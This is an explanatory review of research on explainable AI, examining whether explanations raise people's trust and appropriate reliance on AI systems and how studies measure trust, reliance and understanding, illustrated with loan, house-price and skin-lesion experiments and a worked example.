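# Trust in explanations of AI systems: do results from low-stakes studies hold when decisions matter?

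## Explanations of AI decisions and the studies that test them

Explainable AI is a field of research that develops ways to tell people why an AI system produced a particular output or action, such as refusing a loan or stopping suddenly at a junction. An explanation may be a chart, a rule, a comparison with another case or a few sentences of prose. Developers hope explanations will help people understand the system better and lead them to rely on it more, or at least more wisely. Researchers test this in explainability studies, experiments in which they show people a system's explanations and measure how they respond. Most of these experiments use short tasks in which a mistake has little or no consequence for the participant.

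In a typical experiment from 2025, participants worked at a simulated loan desk on a web page. The explanations they saw ranged from a simple display of which facts about the applicant mattered most to interactive ones that let them change an application and see what the system would then decide. Participants rated their trust on a five-point scale by agreeing or disagreeing with statements about, for example, whether they were wary of the tool or liked using it. The average rating was 2.98 with no explanation, almost exactly neutral, and 4.22 with interactive explanations, slightly above "I agree somewhat".

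That is a large difference on a scale from one to five. But the loans were not real, so no mistake lost a bank money or denied a good borrower a loan. It is unclear whether the same explanations would increase trust as much for a loan officer who has to account for defaults, or for a passenger in a driverless car, and whether the system would deserve the extra trust if they did.

### Why AI systems come with explanations

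Early AI programs often followed rules that one person had written and another could read. A machine learning program instead adjusts its own internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples. The result can be a web of millions of variables (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, 2017). Such programs are called "black boxes" because nobody can follow that web by reading it.

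Two events in 2016 made this difficulty the subject of an organised field, according to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a programme on explainable AI that made users' trust its central objective. The European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the paper says gives people subject to algorithmic decisions a "right to explanation".

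Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no legally binding right of this kind, but others disagreed. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the question in *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A mobile telephone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit standing as insufficient. The Court held that she had a right to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision. The contract would have cost her €10 a month, according to *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) by the technology-law society SCL.

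The law calls for explanations so that people can contest decisions. Much of the research has instead shared DARPA's aim and assumed that explanations increase trust. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) surveys the experiments on this "explainability-trust hypothesis" and describes the evidence as mixed and inconclusive. One reason it discusses is that a good explanation can expose a fault in the system. If an explanation reveals that a system refused a loan applicant because of an irrelevant detail, the loan officer ought to trust the system less, but the explanation will count as a failure in an experiment that looks only for increases in trust.

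### The main forms

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) compares four of the common forms of explanation in a loan experiment. Its 288 participants each practiced on eight loan applications, then accepted or rejected eight more. Some worked without the AI, some saw its prediction, its confidence and its general accuracy, and the rest saw all of that plus one form of explanation.

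*Feature importance* shows how much each fact about a case counted. For a refused applicant, a bar chart might show that a low income pushed strongly towards refusal while a clean credit history pushed weakly towards approval. Cau and Spano computed feature importance with SHAP, a method based on game theory. SHAP adds the facts about an applicant one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each fact changes the output. These averages, which can be positive or negative, add up to the difference between the output for this applicant and the system's average output.

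An explanation by *similar cases* shows earlier applicants who closely resemble the present one, for example "the system would also refuse these three." To find them, Cau and Spano put all the attributes on a common scale and picked the three applications closest to the present one. The display gave the AI's prediction for each neighbour, so participants learned how consistently the system treats such people, not whether those people repaid.

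*Rules* have the form "if the applicant has a poor credit history and asks for more than a certain sum, refuse". Wachter and colleagues give an example from MYCIN, an older medical program: if a bacterium is round and reacts to a stain in a certain way, there is strongly suggestive evidence that it is Neisseria. MYCIN's rules were part of the program itself, but for a machine-learning system, a separate procedure has to search for a rule that matches the system's behaviour. Cau and Spano reported each rule's precision (how reliably the system gives the stated output when the conditions hold) and coverage (the share of all cases to which the rule applies). They set the required precision at 95%.

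A *counterfactual* explanation names a change that would have altered the result. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 is told that she would have received the loan if her income had been £45,000. They define such an explanation as a statement that the system returned score p because certain variables had the values v, and would have returned p′ if those variables had had the values v′. Ideally, v′ is as close to v as possible. This kind of explanation doesn't require knowledge of the system's internal workings. However, several such changes are usually possible, and the one shown may be of no use to the applicant, who can sometimes raise her income but can't lower her age.

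Cau and Spano found that feature importance, the form most studies test, did not significantly improve the accuracy of people's decisions. Participants rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than feature importance, but in a follow-up analysis they decided more accurately with them. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate house prices with an AI's help and later to choose, house by house, between their own estimate and the AI's. People who had seen feature importance or a single counterfactual did not choose the AI's estimate significantly more often than people who had seen no explanation. Only counterfactuals that gave a range of values raised the rate. With about 59 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect, but its results contrast with the jump in ratings at the simulated loan desk.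 Röber and colleagues also cite a count in which only 7% of papers that propose a method for generating counterfactuals test it on users.

The remaining form is *reasons in ordinary language*, such as "I would refuse this loan because the repayments would take up too much of the applicant's income." Language models, the systems behind chatbots, easily produce such reasons for their own answers.

Any of these explanations can be unfaithful, meaning that it does not state what actually produced the output. A system might refuse a loan because of the applicant's postcode but give income as the reason. The risk is greatest when the explanation comes from a simpler model that imitates the system. Wachter and colleagues warn that such an imitation may be accurate close to one case and arbitrarily bad for others. Afroogh and colleagues go further, arguing that if the imitation matched the system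 completely, the system would no longer be a black box, so the explanation of a black box is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness.

This argument is weaker than it seems, because a summary can leave out most of a system and still be right about the one fact that decided a case. It also does little to undermine counterfactuals, since anyone with access to the system can enter the changed figures and look at the result. Explanations in ordinary language are harder to check, because the model that writes the answer also writes the reasons, and readers can't tell from fluent prose whether those reasons had anything to do with the answer.

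An explanation can persuade people that a wrong answer is correct. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) asked participants to judge whether a language model's answers were correct, and measured "false trust", the share of the answers they accepted that were wrong. This rate was much higher than in the other conditions when the explanation argued only for the answer, and lowest when it also gave the points against. Each condition had 25 people, so the exact rates deserve little weight.

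### Trust, reliance and stakes

The definition of trust most often cited in work on machines comes from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on why people use automated systems badly. The review treats trust as an attitude, in which a person expects an agent to further their goals even though the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. The agent can be a machine or another person. People are vulnerable when they have something to lose if the agent fails.

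Mayer, Davis and Schoorman proposed a rival definition in 1995, in which trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. *Trust Us*, a short paper on these two definitions, combines them. A person weighs their favourable or unfavourable attitude to a system against perceived risk (how likely and how bad a harmful outcome seems), then forms an intention to depend on the system or not. Trust in the full sense is the willingness to depend on a system when it could fail and the person would bear the loss. On this model, someone can think equally well of an AI system in two situations but be willing to depend on it in only one.

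Trustworthiness is how far a system deserves people's reliance, whatever they think of it. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) stress that people can trust a system that isn't trustworthy or fail to trust one that is. Lee and See give an example of each. Pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320, while some operators in paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

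Reliance is what a person does with the system's output, such as following its advice. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not determine it. A loan officer may think her bank's AI credit score is excellent and still decide a case without it, because the applicant is waiting and the score takes too long to arrive. Lee and See mention operators like this, who trust the automation but have no time to engage it. An officer who considers the score worthless will still follow it if the bank orders its staff to.

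People's reliance on an AI also depends on their self-confidence, since the alternative is usually their own judgment. In half of the final trials in the house-price experiment, Röber and colleagues hid three of the ten facts about the house. The effect of the explanations disappeared, and all the groups chose the AI in most cases. Röber and colleagues treat such choices as "demonstrated trust", but people may equally have chosen the AI because they had little faith in their own guesses without all the facts.

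Overreliance means following a system when it is wrong. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and could then switch. When the suggestion differed from their choice, people without AI experience who read a text explanation switched in 76.7% of cases if the suggestion was right and 73.3% if it was wrong. The corresponding figures for people with AI experience were 51.1% and 36.9%, so they switched less often and were better at spotting the AI's errors. Measuring only how often people took the AI's advice would have made the text explanation look most successful with the readers it misled most.

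The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. The corresponding attitude is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the system's actual reliability. Lee and See draw it as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability, with overtrust above the line and distrust below. An explanation that raises everyone's trust by the same amount brings people closer to the line only if they started below it. The rise from 2.98 to 4.22 at the simulated loan desk therefore improved calibration if the system was better than people had supposed, and worsened it if not. The ratings alone cannot show which happened, a limitation of questionnaires generally.

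Stakes are the consequences of a decision, and they vary in size, in kind and in who bears them. Cau and Spano describe their loan task as high-stakes because they paid a bonus of £0.12 for each correct decision, which comes to at most £0.96 over eight loans, on top of a £2.70 fee. The bonus gives participants a reason to pay attention, but it is a small stake compared with whether somebody gets a loan. The Austrian telephone contract also involved a small sum, but a real person went without something she wanted because of an assessment that nobody had properly explained to her.

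### Who receives the explanation

The loan officer makes decisions with AI advice. She sees many cases, can overrule the system and may later learn which borrowers defaulted. An explanation is useful to her if it helps her tell good recommendations from bad ones. Her own vulnerability is mostly professional. In an example from Jacovi and colleagues, a wrong score exposes her to a loan that goes unpaid.

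The applicant is the decision subject, the person somebody else decides about. The same wrong score could lead to her being refused a loan or charged a higher interest rate than she deserves. She typically sees only her own decision, so she can't learn from repeated cases how reliable the system is. Jacovi and colleagues' account of trust applies to her only if she can choose whether to use the system, and often she can't. Reliance then hardly describes her position, and Wachter and colleagues propose other aims for the explanations she receives: to help her understand the decision, contest it, and learn what would have to change for a better result next time. An explanation could achieve all of these aims and still reduce her trust in the lender.

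A passenger in an autonomous vehicle is in a third position. He chooses to let the system act, whereas the refused applicant may have had no such choice. Once he is in the car, the system acts without first giving him a recommendation to accept or reject. An explanation such as "slowing down for a cyclist" reaches him when the car is already braking, and he may be hurt if the system is wrong. He relies on the system by getting in, by staying in and, to varying degrees, by taking his eyes off the road.

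## How trust is measured: questionnaires and behaviour

Researchers cannot directly observe a person's willingness to depend on an AI system, so they can either ask about it in a questionnaire or infer it from whether the person follows the system's advice. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. Questionnaires are quick and cheap to run, but people's answers may not match their behaviour.

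### The questionnaires

The simplest questionnaire has one item. A participant reads "I trust this AI to judge loan applications" and marks how strongly she agrees. This takes a few seconds, so researchers can repeat it after every case. But "trust" can mean several things to her, for example that the system is accurate or that the bank behind it is honest, and researchers can't tell from a single answer which she meant. Research teams also tend to write their own items and use them in only one study, which makes results hard to compare.

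A scale combines several items into one score. The most widely used trust scale in research on people and AI is the Jian scale, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000 for automated systems in general. People rate twelve statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven statements are favourable, such as "I am confident in the AI", and five are unfavourable, such as "The AI is deceptive". The original statements refer to "the system" rather than "the AI", and researchers often adapt them to their own experiments. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that in more than half of publications, researchers alter the validated questionnaires they use, and that few then check whether the altered version still works.

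Körber published the Trust in Automation scale in 2019, and it is separate from Lee and See's review of the same name. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, say the scale measures the belief that a system will perform its tasks reliably and effectively. They reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, and five used the scale.

Hoffman and colleagues proposed a third scale for research on explainable AI. People rate eight statements, some adapted from older scales including Jian's, from 1 ("I disagree strongly") to 5 ("I agree strongly"). The statements include "The outputs of the AI are very predictable", and only one, "I am wary of the AI", is unfavourable. The ratings at the simulated loan desk came from a five-point scale with a similar statement about wariness.

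### Which scales hold up

Averaging several questionnaire items makes sense only if they measure the same thing. If one attitude explains all the answers, a person who calls the AI dependable should also tend to call it reliable and to deny that it is deceptive. Factor analysis tests how closely a single underlying score for each person can reproduce the correlations between all the items.

Hoffman and colleagues had published no such test of their scale, and earlier tests of the Jian scale mostly concerned older kinds of automation. Scharowski and colleagues therefore recruited 1,485 US residents and showed each of them a video of an autonomous car and a video of a chatbot, with one system performing well and the other badly. The good car drove through a city without incident, while the bad one approached a crossing without seeming to slow down for a pedestrian. The good chatbot answered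 simple questions correctly, and the bad one claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000. After each video, participants filled in both scales.

On both scales, people rated the good systems higher than the bad ones. On Hoffman's scale, the good car averaged 3.14 out of 5 and the bad car 1.65. This is a fairly easy test, since a chatbot that gets elementary arithmetic wrong would score lower on almost any measure of trust. An explanation usually changes people's impression of a system much less than such errors do.

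In the factor analysis, a model with one underlying score fitted Hoffman's scale well. Its RMSEA, a common measure of misfit that should ideally be below 0.06, was 0.073, which many researchers accept. The other measures of fit were good. The model also fitted the responses to each of the four videos separately, apart from a high RMSEA for the good chatbot.

The Jian scale's RMSEA was 0.157. Its items fell into two groups, which Scharowski and colleagues interpret as trust and distrust. Two items fitted badly, because "I am wary of the AI" belonged about equally to both groups and "I am familiar with the AI" was only weakly related to the other items. A version that dropped these items and scored trust and distrust separately fitted better, but its RMSEA was still 0.110, and the fit was inadequate for three of the four videos. Scharowski and colleagues recommend that researchers using the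 scale calculate separate scores for trust and distrust and never combine them.

A merged score can hide the difference between having no opinion of a system and having strong mixed views. To calculate the score, researchers reverse the ratings of the five unfavourable statements, so that 1 becomes 7, and average all twelve ratings. Someone who knows nothing about the system and answers "not at all" (1) to every statement gets 3.5. Someone who has seen the system do some things very well and others very badly, and answers "extremely" (7) to every statement, gets 4.5. Both scores are close to the midpoint of 4.

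### Whether distrust is a separate thing

Scharowski and colleagues think trust and distrust may be distinct attitudes that a person can hold together, although distrust is usually treated as the low end of trust. They give the example of someone who has learned that a chatbot writes good poems but invents scientific references. She uses it freely for poems and checks every reference, so her trust and distrust are both high, and both are justified.

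Their evidence also includes people's feelings about the videos. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Distrust had a correlation of 0.46 with negative feelings such as fear and only −0.14 with positive ones. Trust had a correlation of 0.40 with positive feelings and −0.32 with negative ones. The two patterns don't quite mirror each other, as they should if distrust were just the opposite of trust.

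But the wording of the items could also explain this evidence. All the distrust items in the Jian scale are unfavourable statements and all the trust items are favourable ones. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, and others have trouble with negative wording, so the items could split into two groups even if they measured only one attitude. The two scores were also strongly correlated, at −0.67, but this figure is hard to interpret because it pools videos of good and bad systems, a contrast that raises trust and lowers distrust at the same time. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't settle the matter.

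A loan officer who learns from an explanation that the system relies on an irrelevant detail has something specific to distrust, and she might start checking the cases where that detail appears. Hoffman's scale would show only that her trust had fallen, and it would give the same result for an officer who found the explanation confusing and no longer knew what to think. Only 6% of papers on people's interaction with AI measure distrust, according to a survey that Scharowski and colleagues cite.

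### Measures of behaviour

Researchers can instead measure trust by what people decide. The *agreement rate* is the share of all cases in which a person's final answer matches the AI's. It is easy to calculate, but it includes cases in which the person would have given the same answer without advice. A loan officer with little trust in the AI can still have a high agreement rate because she and the AI judge loans alike.

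The *switch rate* avoids this by comparing two answers. The participant first decides alone, then sees the AI's suggestion and decides again. The switch rate is the share of disagreements in which she moves to the AI's answer. It measures how often the advice changes her mind, but not whether she was right to change it.

Schemmer and colleagues introduced two measures in 2023 that do:

- *Relative AI reliance* covers the cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which she switched to the AI's answer.
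- *Relative self-reliance* covers the cases in which the person was first right and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these in which she kept her own answer.

Someone who switches at every disagreement scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second. Someone who never switches scores 0% and 100%, and someone who tosses a coin averages 50% on each. The two scores add up to 100% in all three cases because none of these people uses information about who is right. A total above 100% means a person can to some extent tell good advice from bad.

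*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* reports that, among people who read a text explanation, those without AI experience scored a total of 103% and those with it scored 114%. If the task allowed only two answers, guessing would give a total of about 100%, so the group without AI experience did barely better than chance.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Two groups of loan officers each judge the same 100 applications, and every application should be either approved or refused. The officers first decide alone. Both they and the AI are right in 50 cases, only the AI is right in 30, only the officers are right in 10, and neither is right in the remaining 10. Nobody changes an answer that matches the AI's.

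Officers in group A are easily persuaded. They switch to the AI's answer in 24 of the 30 cases where they are wrong at first and the AI is right, but keep their own answer in only 4 of the 10 cases where they are right and the AI is wrong. Officers in group B switch in 18 of the 30 and keep their own answer in 9 of the 10.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 90% | 79% |
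| Switch rate | 75% | 47.5% |
| Relative AI reliance | 80% | 60% |
| Relative self-reliance | 40% | 90% |
| Final accuracy | 78% | 77% |
| Loss, if abandoning a right answer costs 10 and any other error costs 1 | 76 | 32 |

The agreement rate includes the 10 cases in which the officers and the AI were both wrong, because with only two possible answers they must have given the same wrong one. Group A therefore agrees with the AI in 60 cases from the start and in 30 more after switching. Its final answers are right in 50 + 24 + 4 = 78 cases, and group B's are right in 50 + 18 + 9 = 77.

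A researcher who measured only agreement would conclude that group A trusts the AI more, and one who measured only accuracy would find almost no difference between the groups. But suppose the 10 applications that only the officers judged correctly involve much larger loans, so that a mistake on one of them costs 10 and any other mistake costs 1. Group A abandons the right answer on 6 of these applications and makes 16 other errors, for a loss of 76. Group B abandons the right answer on 1 and makes 22 other errors, for a loss of 32.

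Group B would still have the smaller loss under a less extreme penalty, provided that abandoning a right answer is penalised more than 1.2 times as heavily as another error. Officers who always followed the AI would have the highest accuracy, 80%, but also the highest loss, 110. Officers who ignored it would be right only 60% of the time, but their loss would be 40, far less than group A's. To judge whether an explanation helps, a researcher must therefore know which errors it prevents and how serious those errors are.

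### A field without agreed measures

Few experiments report enough to allow such a calculation. Raees and Papangelis started with 729 search results and kept only the 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour in some form. Sixteen of these reported final accuracy, and 13 reported overreliance. Ten used relative AI reliance, and nine used relative self-reliance. Two used a method from Cabitza and colleagues, who classify every case by whether the AI's influence on the decision was beneficial or harmful.

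Studies can use the word "overreliance" for different quantities. Under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, a case counts as overreliance whenever the final answer repeats the AI's mistake. Group A does this in 16 of the 20 cases in which the AI is wrong, a rate of 80%. The formula in their appendix counts only the right answers that a person abandoned and divides by the number of initial disagreements. By that formula, group A's overreliance is 6 out of 40, or 15%. A reader who compares overreliance rates from two papers without checking the definitions could mistake such a gap for an effect of the explanations.

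The review also casts doubt on who and what researchers have been measuring. Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately, but their review supports this mainly by clarifying the concepts. Finding out how closely ratings and behaviour are related requires measuring both in the same people.

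### What people say and what they do

In *Not All Trust is the Same* (2026), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues did this with 298 people recruited online. Participants imagined working in a student support office. They saw the records of 15 real university students, including grades, exams passed and tuition debts, and judged whether each would graduate or drop out. An AI made a prediction for every student, and four of the 15 predictions were wrong. The AI was a simulation whose errors the researchers had set in advance.

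Half the participants saw the AI's prediction immediately, and the other half had to make a first decision without it. Each half was split again into people who saw only the prediction and people who also saw the three facts about the student that best supported it, making four groups. Nobody learned during the task whether a decision had been correct. At the end, participants filled in a shortened version of the Human-Computer Trust questionnaire, a scale from 2000. Spillner and colleagues had removed items that didn't fit the task, and Scharowski and colleagues say this kind of change requires a new validation.

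Average stated trust was 3.22 out of 5, slightly above neutral. People agreed with the AI in 73% of cases. Those who had made a first decision changed it in 35% of the cases where the AI disagreed. Stated trust had a correlation of 0.25 with both the agreement rate and the switch rate, so it accounts for about 6% of the variation in each. Spillner and colleagues conclude that questionnaires and behaviour measure separate but weakly related things.

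The true link is probably stronger than 0.25, however, because an agreement rate from only 15 cases depends heavily on chance. If every participant had had the same 73% probability of agreeing on every case, their rates would still have varied with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 12.5 points. Some cases were surely easier than others, which would leave more room for real differences between people, but much of the variation must still be chance, which a questionnaire can't predict. The measure of overreliance is even coarser, because with four wrong predictions a participant can score only 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

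Different factors affected reported trust and behaviour, which is better evidence that the two differ. People who felt they knew enough about university studies reported more trust in the AI but did not follow it more often. Having to make a first decision did not significantly change average reported trust, but it made people more likely to accept the AI's wrong predictions. Chance variation between participants doesn't easily explain this second result, since behaviour changed in a way the questionnaire did not detect.

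The explanations had no significant effect on agreement or overreliance. Their effect on stated trust depended on the procedure. Stated trust was slightly higher with explanations than without among people who decided before seeing the prediction (3.34 against 3.20), but slightly lower among people who saw the prediction immediately (3.09 against 3.25). These differences are far smaller than the rise of 1.24 at the simulated loan desk. But they are in opposite directions, so testing only one procedure would have led to a misleading general conclusion about explanations.

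This is a problem for the more informative behavioural measures, because the switch rate, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance all require a first answer. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 asked for one. If asking for a first answer changes how people treat the advice, the results may not apply to a product that shows its advice immediately. The direction of the change is also uncertain, since an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues found that a first answer reduced overreliance. Spillner and colleagues advise researchers to use the two-answer procedure to learn how people's judgment complements the AI's, and then to test the finished system with the procedure its users will follow.

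The participants were not responsible for any students, and each received £3 whatever they decided. Spillner and colleagues concede that this may have reduced participants' engagement, but argue that carelessness can't easily explain the result about first decisions. Careless people would accept the AI's prediction if they saw it immediately, and would keep their own answer if they had already given one. Carelessness would therefore produce more overreliance among people who saw the prediction immediately, but the experiment found more among those who answered first. The argument is reasonable, but they assume that all careless people would behave this way. Someone who made a hasty first guess may be willing to abandon it.

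### Comparing ratings with the system's performance

Assessing calibration means comparing people's trust ratings with how well the system works. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tried to do this with 418 people in the UK and an AI that assesses photographs of skin lesions. Each participant looked at 15 cases. For each case, they saw the AI's melanoma score and a reliability score, which indicated how closely the image resembled the AI's training images. The display also highlighted the parts of the image that had most influenced the prediction.

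After every case, participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy they thought it was and how accurate they thought it was. They also completed a 30-item questionnaire, the Trust in AI Scale, before and after the task. The 10% of participants who estimated accuracy best could earn a £1.50 bonus. Ventura and colleagues defined calibration as the distance between a person's ratings and several measures of the AI's performance, such as its accuracy on the cases that person had seen.

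Participants received one of five introductions beforehand. The first had no example predictions, the second had two confident ones, the third had two unconfident ones, and the fourth had one of each. The fifth also had one of each, plus a warning that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction even though the lesion was the same.

Whether people had seen confident or unconfident examples made no detectable difference. The warning did affect people's slider ratings, mainly compared with the introduction that had no examples. It had no significant effect on questionnaire scores once the analysis controlled for existing differences between the groups. Of these differences, only people's general tendency to trust AI systems predicted their scores. A long questionnaire about the whole system may therefore reflect attitudes people already had, and not be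 sensitive enough to detect what an explanation or a warning has taught them about particular cases.

The slider ratings for trust and trustworthiness had a correlation of 0.93, and their correlations with estimated accuracy were almost as high, at 0.87 and 0.91 respectively. The participants either didn't see the difference between trust and trustworthiness or had no reason to express it, because they had nothing to entrust to the AI. Ventura and colleagues merged the two sliders for the rest of their analysis.

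On average, people set the merged slider at 70 and the accuracy slider at 72, close to the AI's actual accuracy on the cases they saw. Averages can match this closely even if nobody can tell a good prediction from a bad one. For example, if about 70% of the 15 predictions were right, a participant who left the slider at 70 for all of them would be well calibrated overall but have no idea which ones to reject.

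Ventura and colleagues divided the photographs into five sets and gave each participant one of them. The set explained about 31% of the variation in how far people's trust ratings were from the AI's performance, while the introduction explained about 3%. They take this to mean that people noticed how good the predictions were, but the calculation does not support so strong a conclusion. Several of the performance measures differed between sets, so the distances would have differed even if everyone had left the slider at 70. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, so people may have noticed something about the quality of the predictions, but much less than the 31% suggests.

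There was also no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases. However, participants never learned the correct diagnoses, so this result is little guide to whether experience can improve calibration. The statistical models meant to track calibration from case to case also failed to give reliable estimates. Because participants never had to accept or reject a prediction, the experiment did not test whether people with well-calibrated ratings would also rely on the AI appropriately.

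### The case for keeping questionnaires

The main argument for keeping questionnaires, even though stated trust is a poor guide to reliance, is that attitudes may determine whether people use a system at all. Participants in an experiment have to respond to the advice on the screen, but a loan officer who dislikes a tool may never open it, and her skill at telling good advice from bad then makes no difference. Raees and Papangelis favour behavioural measures for appropriate reliance, but they describe trust as fundamental to people's willingness to adopt automated systems. Spillner and colleagues recommend measuring attitudes when developers care about the acceptability of a system as well as the quality of decisions made with it.

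The argument is plausible, but these experiments don't test it. Spillner and colleagues did not offer participants the choice of working without the AI, and Ventura and colleagues did not find out who would have used the skin-lesion system on their own photographs. To test the argument directly, researchers could ask people about their trust, leave them free to use the system or not, and check some weeks later who was still using it.

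Questionnaires can also reveal attitudes that don't show in people's behaviour. If a bank orders its officers to follow the AI, their agreement rate will be close to 100%, but their answers might show that most of them consider it unreliable. The bank would want to know this before it removed other checks.

The behavioural formulas don't apply to a refused loan applicant or a passenger in an autonomous vehicle, since neither has a switch rate. Researchers can observe whether the applicant appeals or tries another lender, but she may do neither because she has no time or no alternative. They can observe whether the passenger keeps watching the road. In both cases, researchers still have to ask the person to find out how an explanation affected their attitude.

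## How understanding is measured, and what proxy tasks miss

Developers often hope that explanations will increase trust by improving understanding. A loan officer who sees how a system reaches its decisions, for example, should know when she can depend on it. To test this idea, researchers need to measure understanding. As with trust, they can either ask people how well they think they understand the system (*felt understanding*) or measure how well they do on a task that requires understanding it (*tested understanding*).

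An explanation can make people feel that they understand an AI system better, even when no one has tested whether they do. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people looked at charts explaining an AI's behaviour, with and without an added explanation by a language model. The added text raised their ratings of both understanding and trust. But people might give higher ratings for both simply because they like having a clear paragraph next to a chart.

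### Tests of understanding

The most common test is *forward simulation*, which *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines as predicting the system's output from an input and an explanation, whether or not that output is correct. A loan officer who knows that the system wrongly penalises short employment should predict a refusal even for an applicant she would approve.

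*Counterfactual simulation* tests whether people know how the output depends on the input. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, people see an input, its output and an explanation, then say what would have to change to produce a different output. In another version, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) attributes to Hase and Bansal, the researcher changes the input and people predict the new output. For example, they might predict whether a system that refused an applicant with an income of £30,000 would also refuse her at £40,000.

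Researchers can also test whether people notice the system's mistakes. Someone who knows what a system bases its answers on should be more likely to notice when it has used the wrong information. Relative self-reliance measures how often people keep a right answer when the AI is wrong, so it partly captures this ability.

People can do well on prediction tests without understanding the system. If an AI is usually right, anyone who knows the right answer can usually predict the AI's. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, therefore told participants to predict a "robot's" answers rather than give their own. Participants saw the robot's answer to a yes/no question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and predicted its answer to a related one, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car. The robot was a language model, and its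 own explanations made people's predictions more accurate.

Hong and Roth also had two other language models take the test. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15. The stronger model could already predict more of the answers without help, so it had less to gain. How useful an explanation looks can therefore depend on who takes the test.

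In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a task in which prior knowledge was no help. They showed 200 people graphs of artificial data that a simulated AI sorted into class A or class B. Each graph had a highlighted stretch that the AI had supposedly used to choose the class. Participants practised on 20 graphs, learning the AI's answer after each one, and then predicted its answers for 20 more. For one group the highlighting matched the stretch the AI really used, while for the other three it overlapped with that stretch by 85%, 70% or 55%.

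People predicted less accurately when explanations were 70% or 55% correct than when they were fully correct, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants did much better than chance. A faithful explanation may therefore not improve many people's understanding.

When Baer and colleagues asked participants what pattern the AI was using, some who had predicted its answers well described the wrong one. They may have found a rule of thumb that happened to give the same answers as the AI's rule, but would fail on cases where the two rules give different answers. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) makes the related point that testing whether people can predict a model does not establish whether they have understood the explanation itself.

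In an exploratory analysis, participants' ratings of their own understanding were related to their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. If this finding holds, self-rated understanding is least informative when an explanation is misleading, and people using a real system rarely know how faithful its explanations are.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* found a similar problem in a test of spotting errors. After each question, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The AI's reasoning trace, the text it produced while working towards the answer, scored lowest, with 56.5% of responses calling it helpful. One-sided arguments for the answer scored highest, although the researchers had generated them separately and the AI had not used them to reach its answer. These arguments had also produced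 the most false trust.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also overrate their understanding of things much simpler than AI systems. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their experiments, in which people rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the items. People overrated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, stories or procedures.

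*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. Similarly, a loan officer who has used a scoring system for a year may feel she knows how it works when she mainly knows where to click and what a high score means.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested for the illusion with explanations of an AI that predicted whether borrowers would default. In their online study, 107 crowd workers first spent about five minutes looking at loan requests and the AI's predictions. They then saw the same kind of table with SHAP explanations, in which red or blue shading showed how much each fact had raised or lowered the predicted risk. Next they described in writing how the AI worked, predicted its output in eight cases, and learned how many they had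 got right. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage.

| Stage | Average felt understanding |
|---|---|
| Predictions without explanations | 4.33 |
| Predictions with explanations | 4.75 |
| After writing a description | 4.61 |
| After the prediction test | 4.63 |
| After seeing the test results | 3.64 |

Participants predicted an average of 2.66 cases correctly, when guessing would have given 1.86. They had learned something about the AI, but much less than they believed. A researcher who stopped at the second stage would have reported only that explanations improved understanding.

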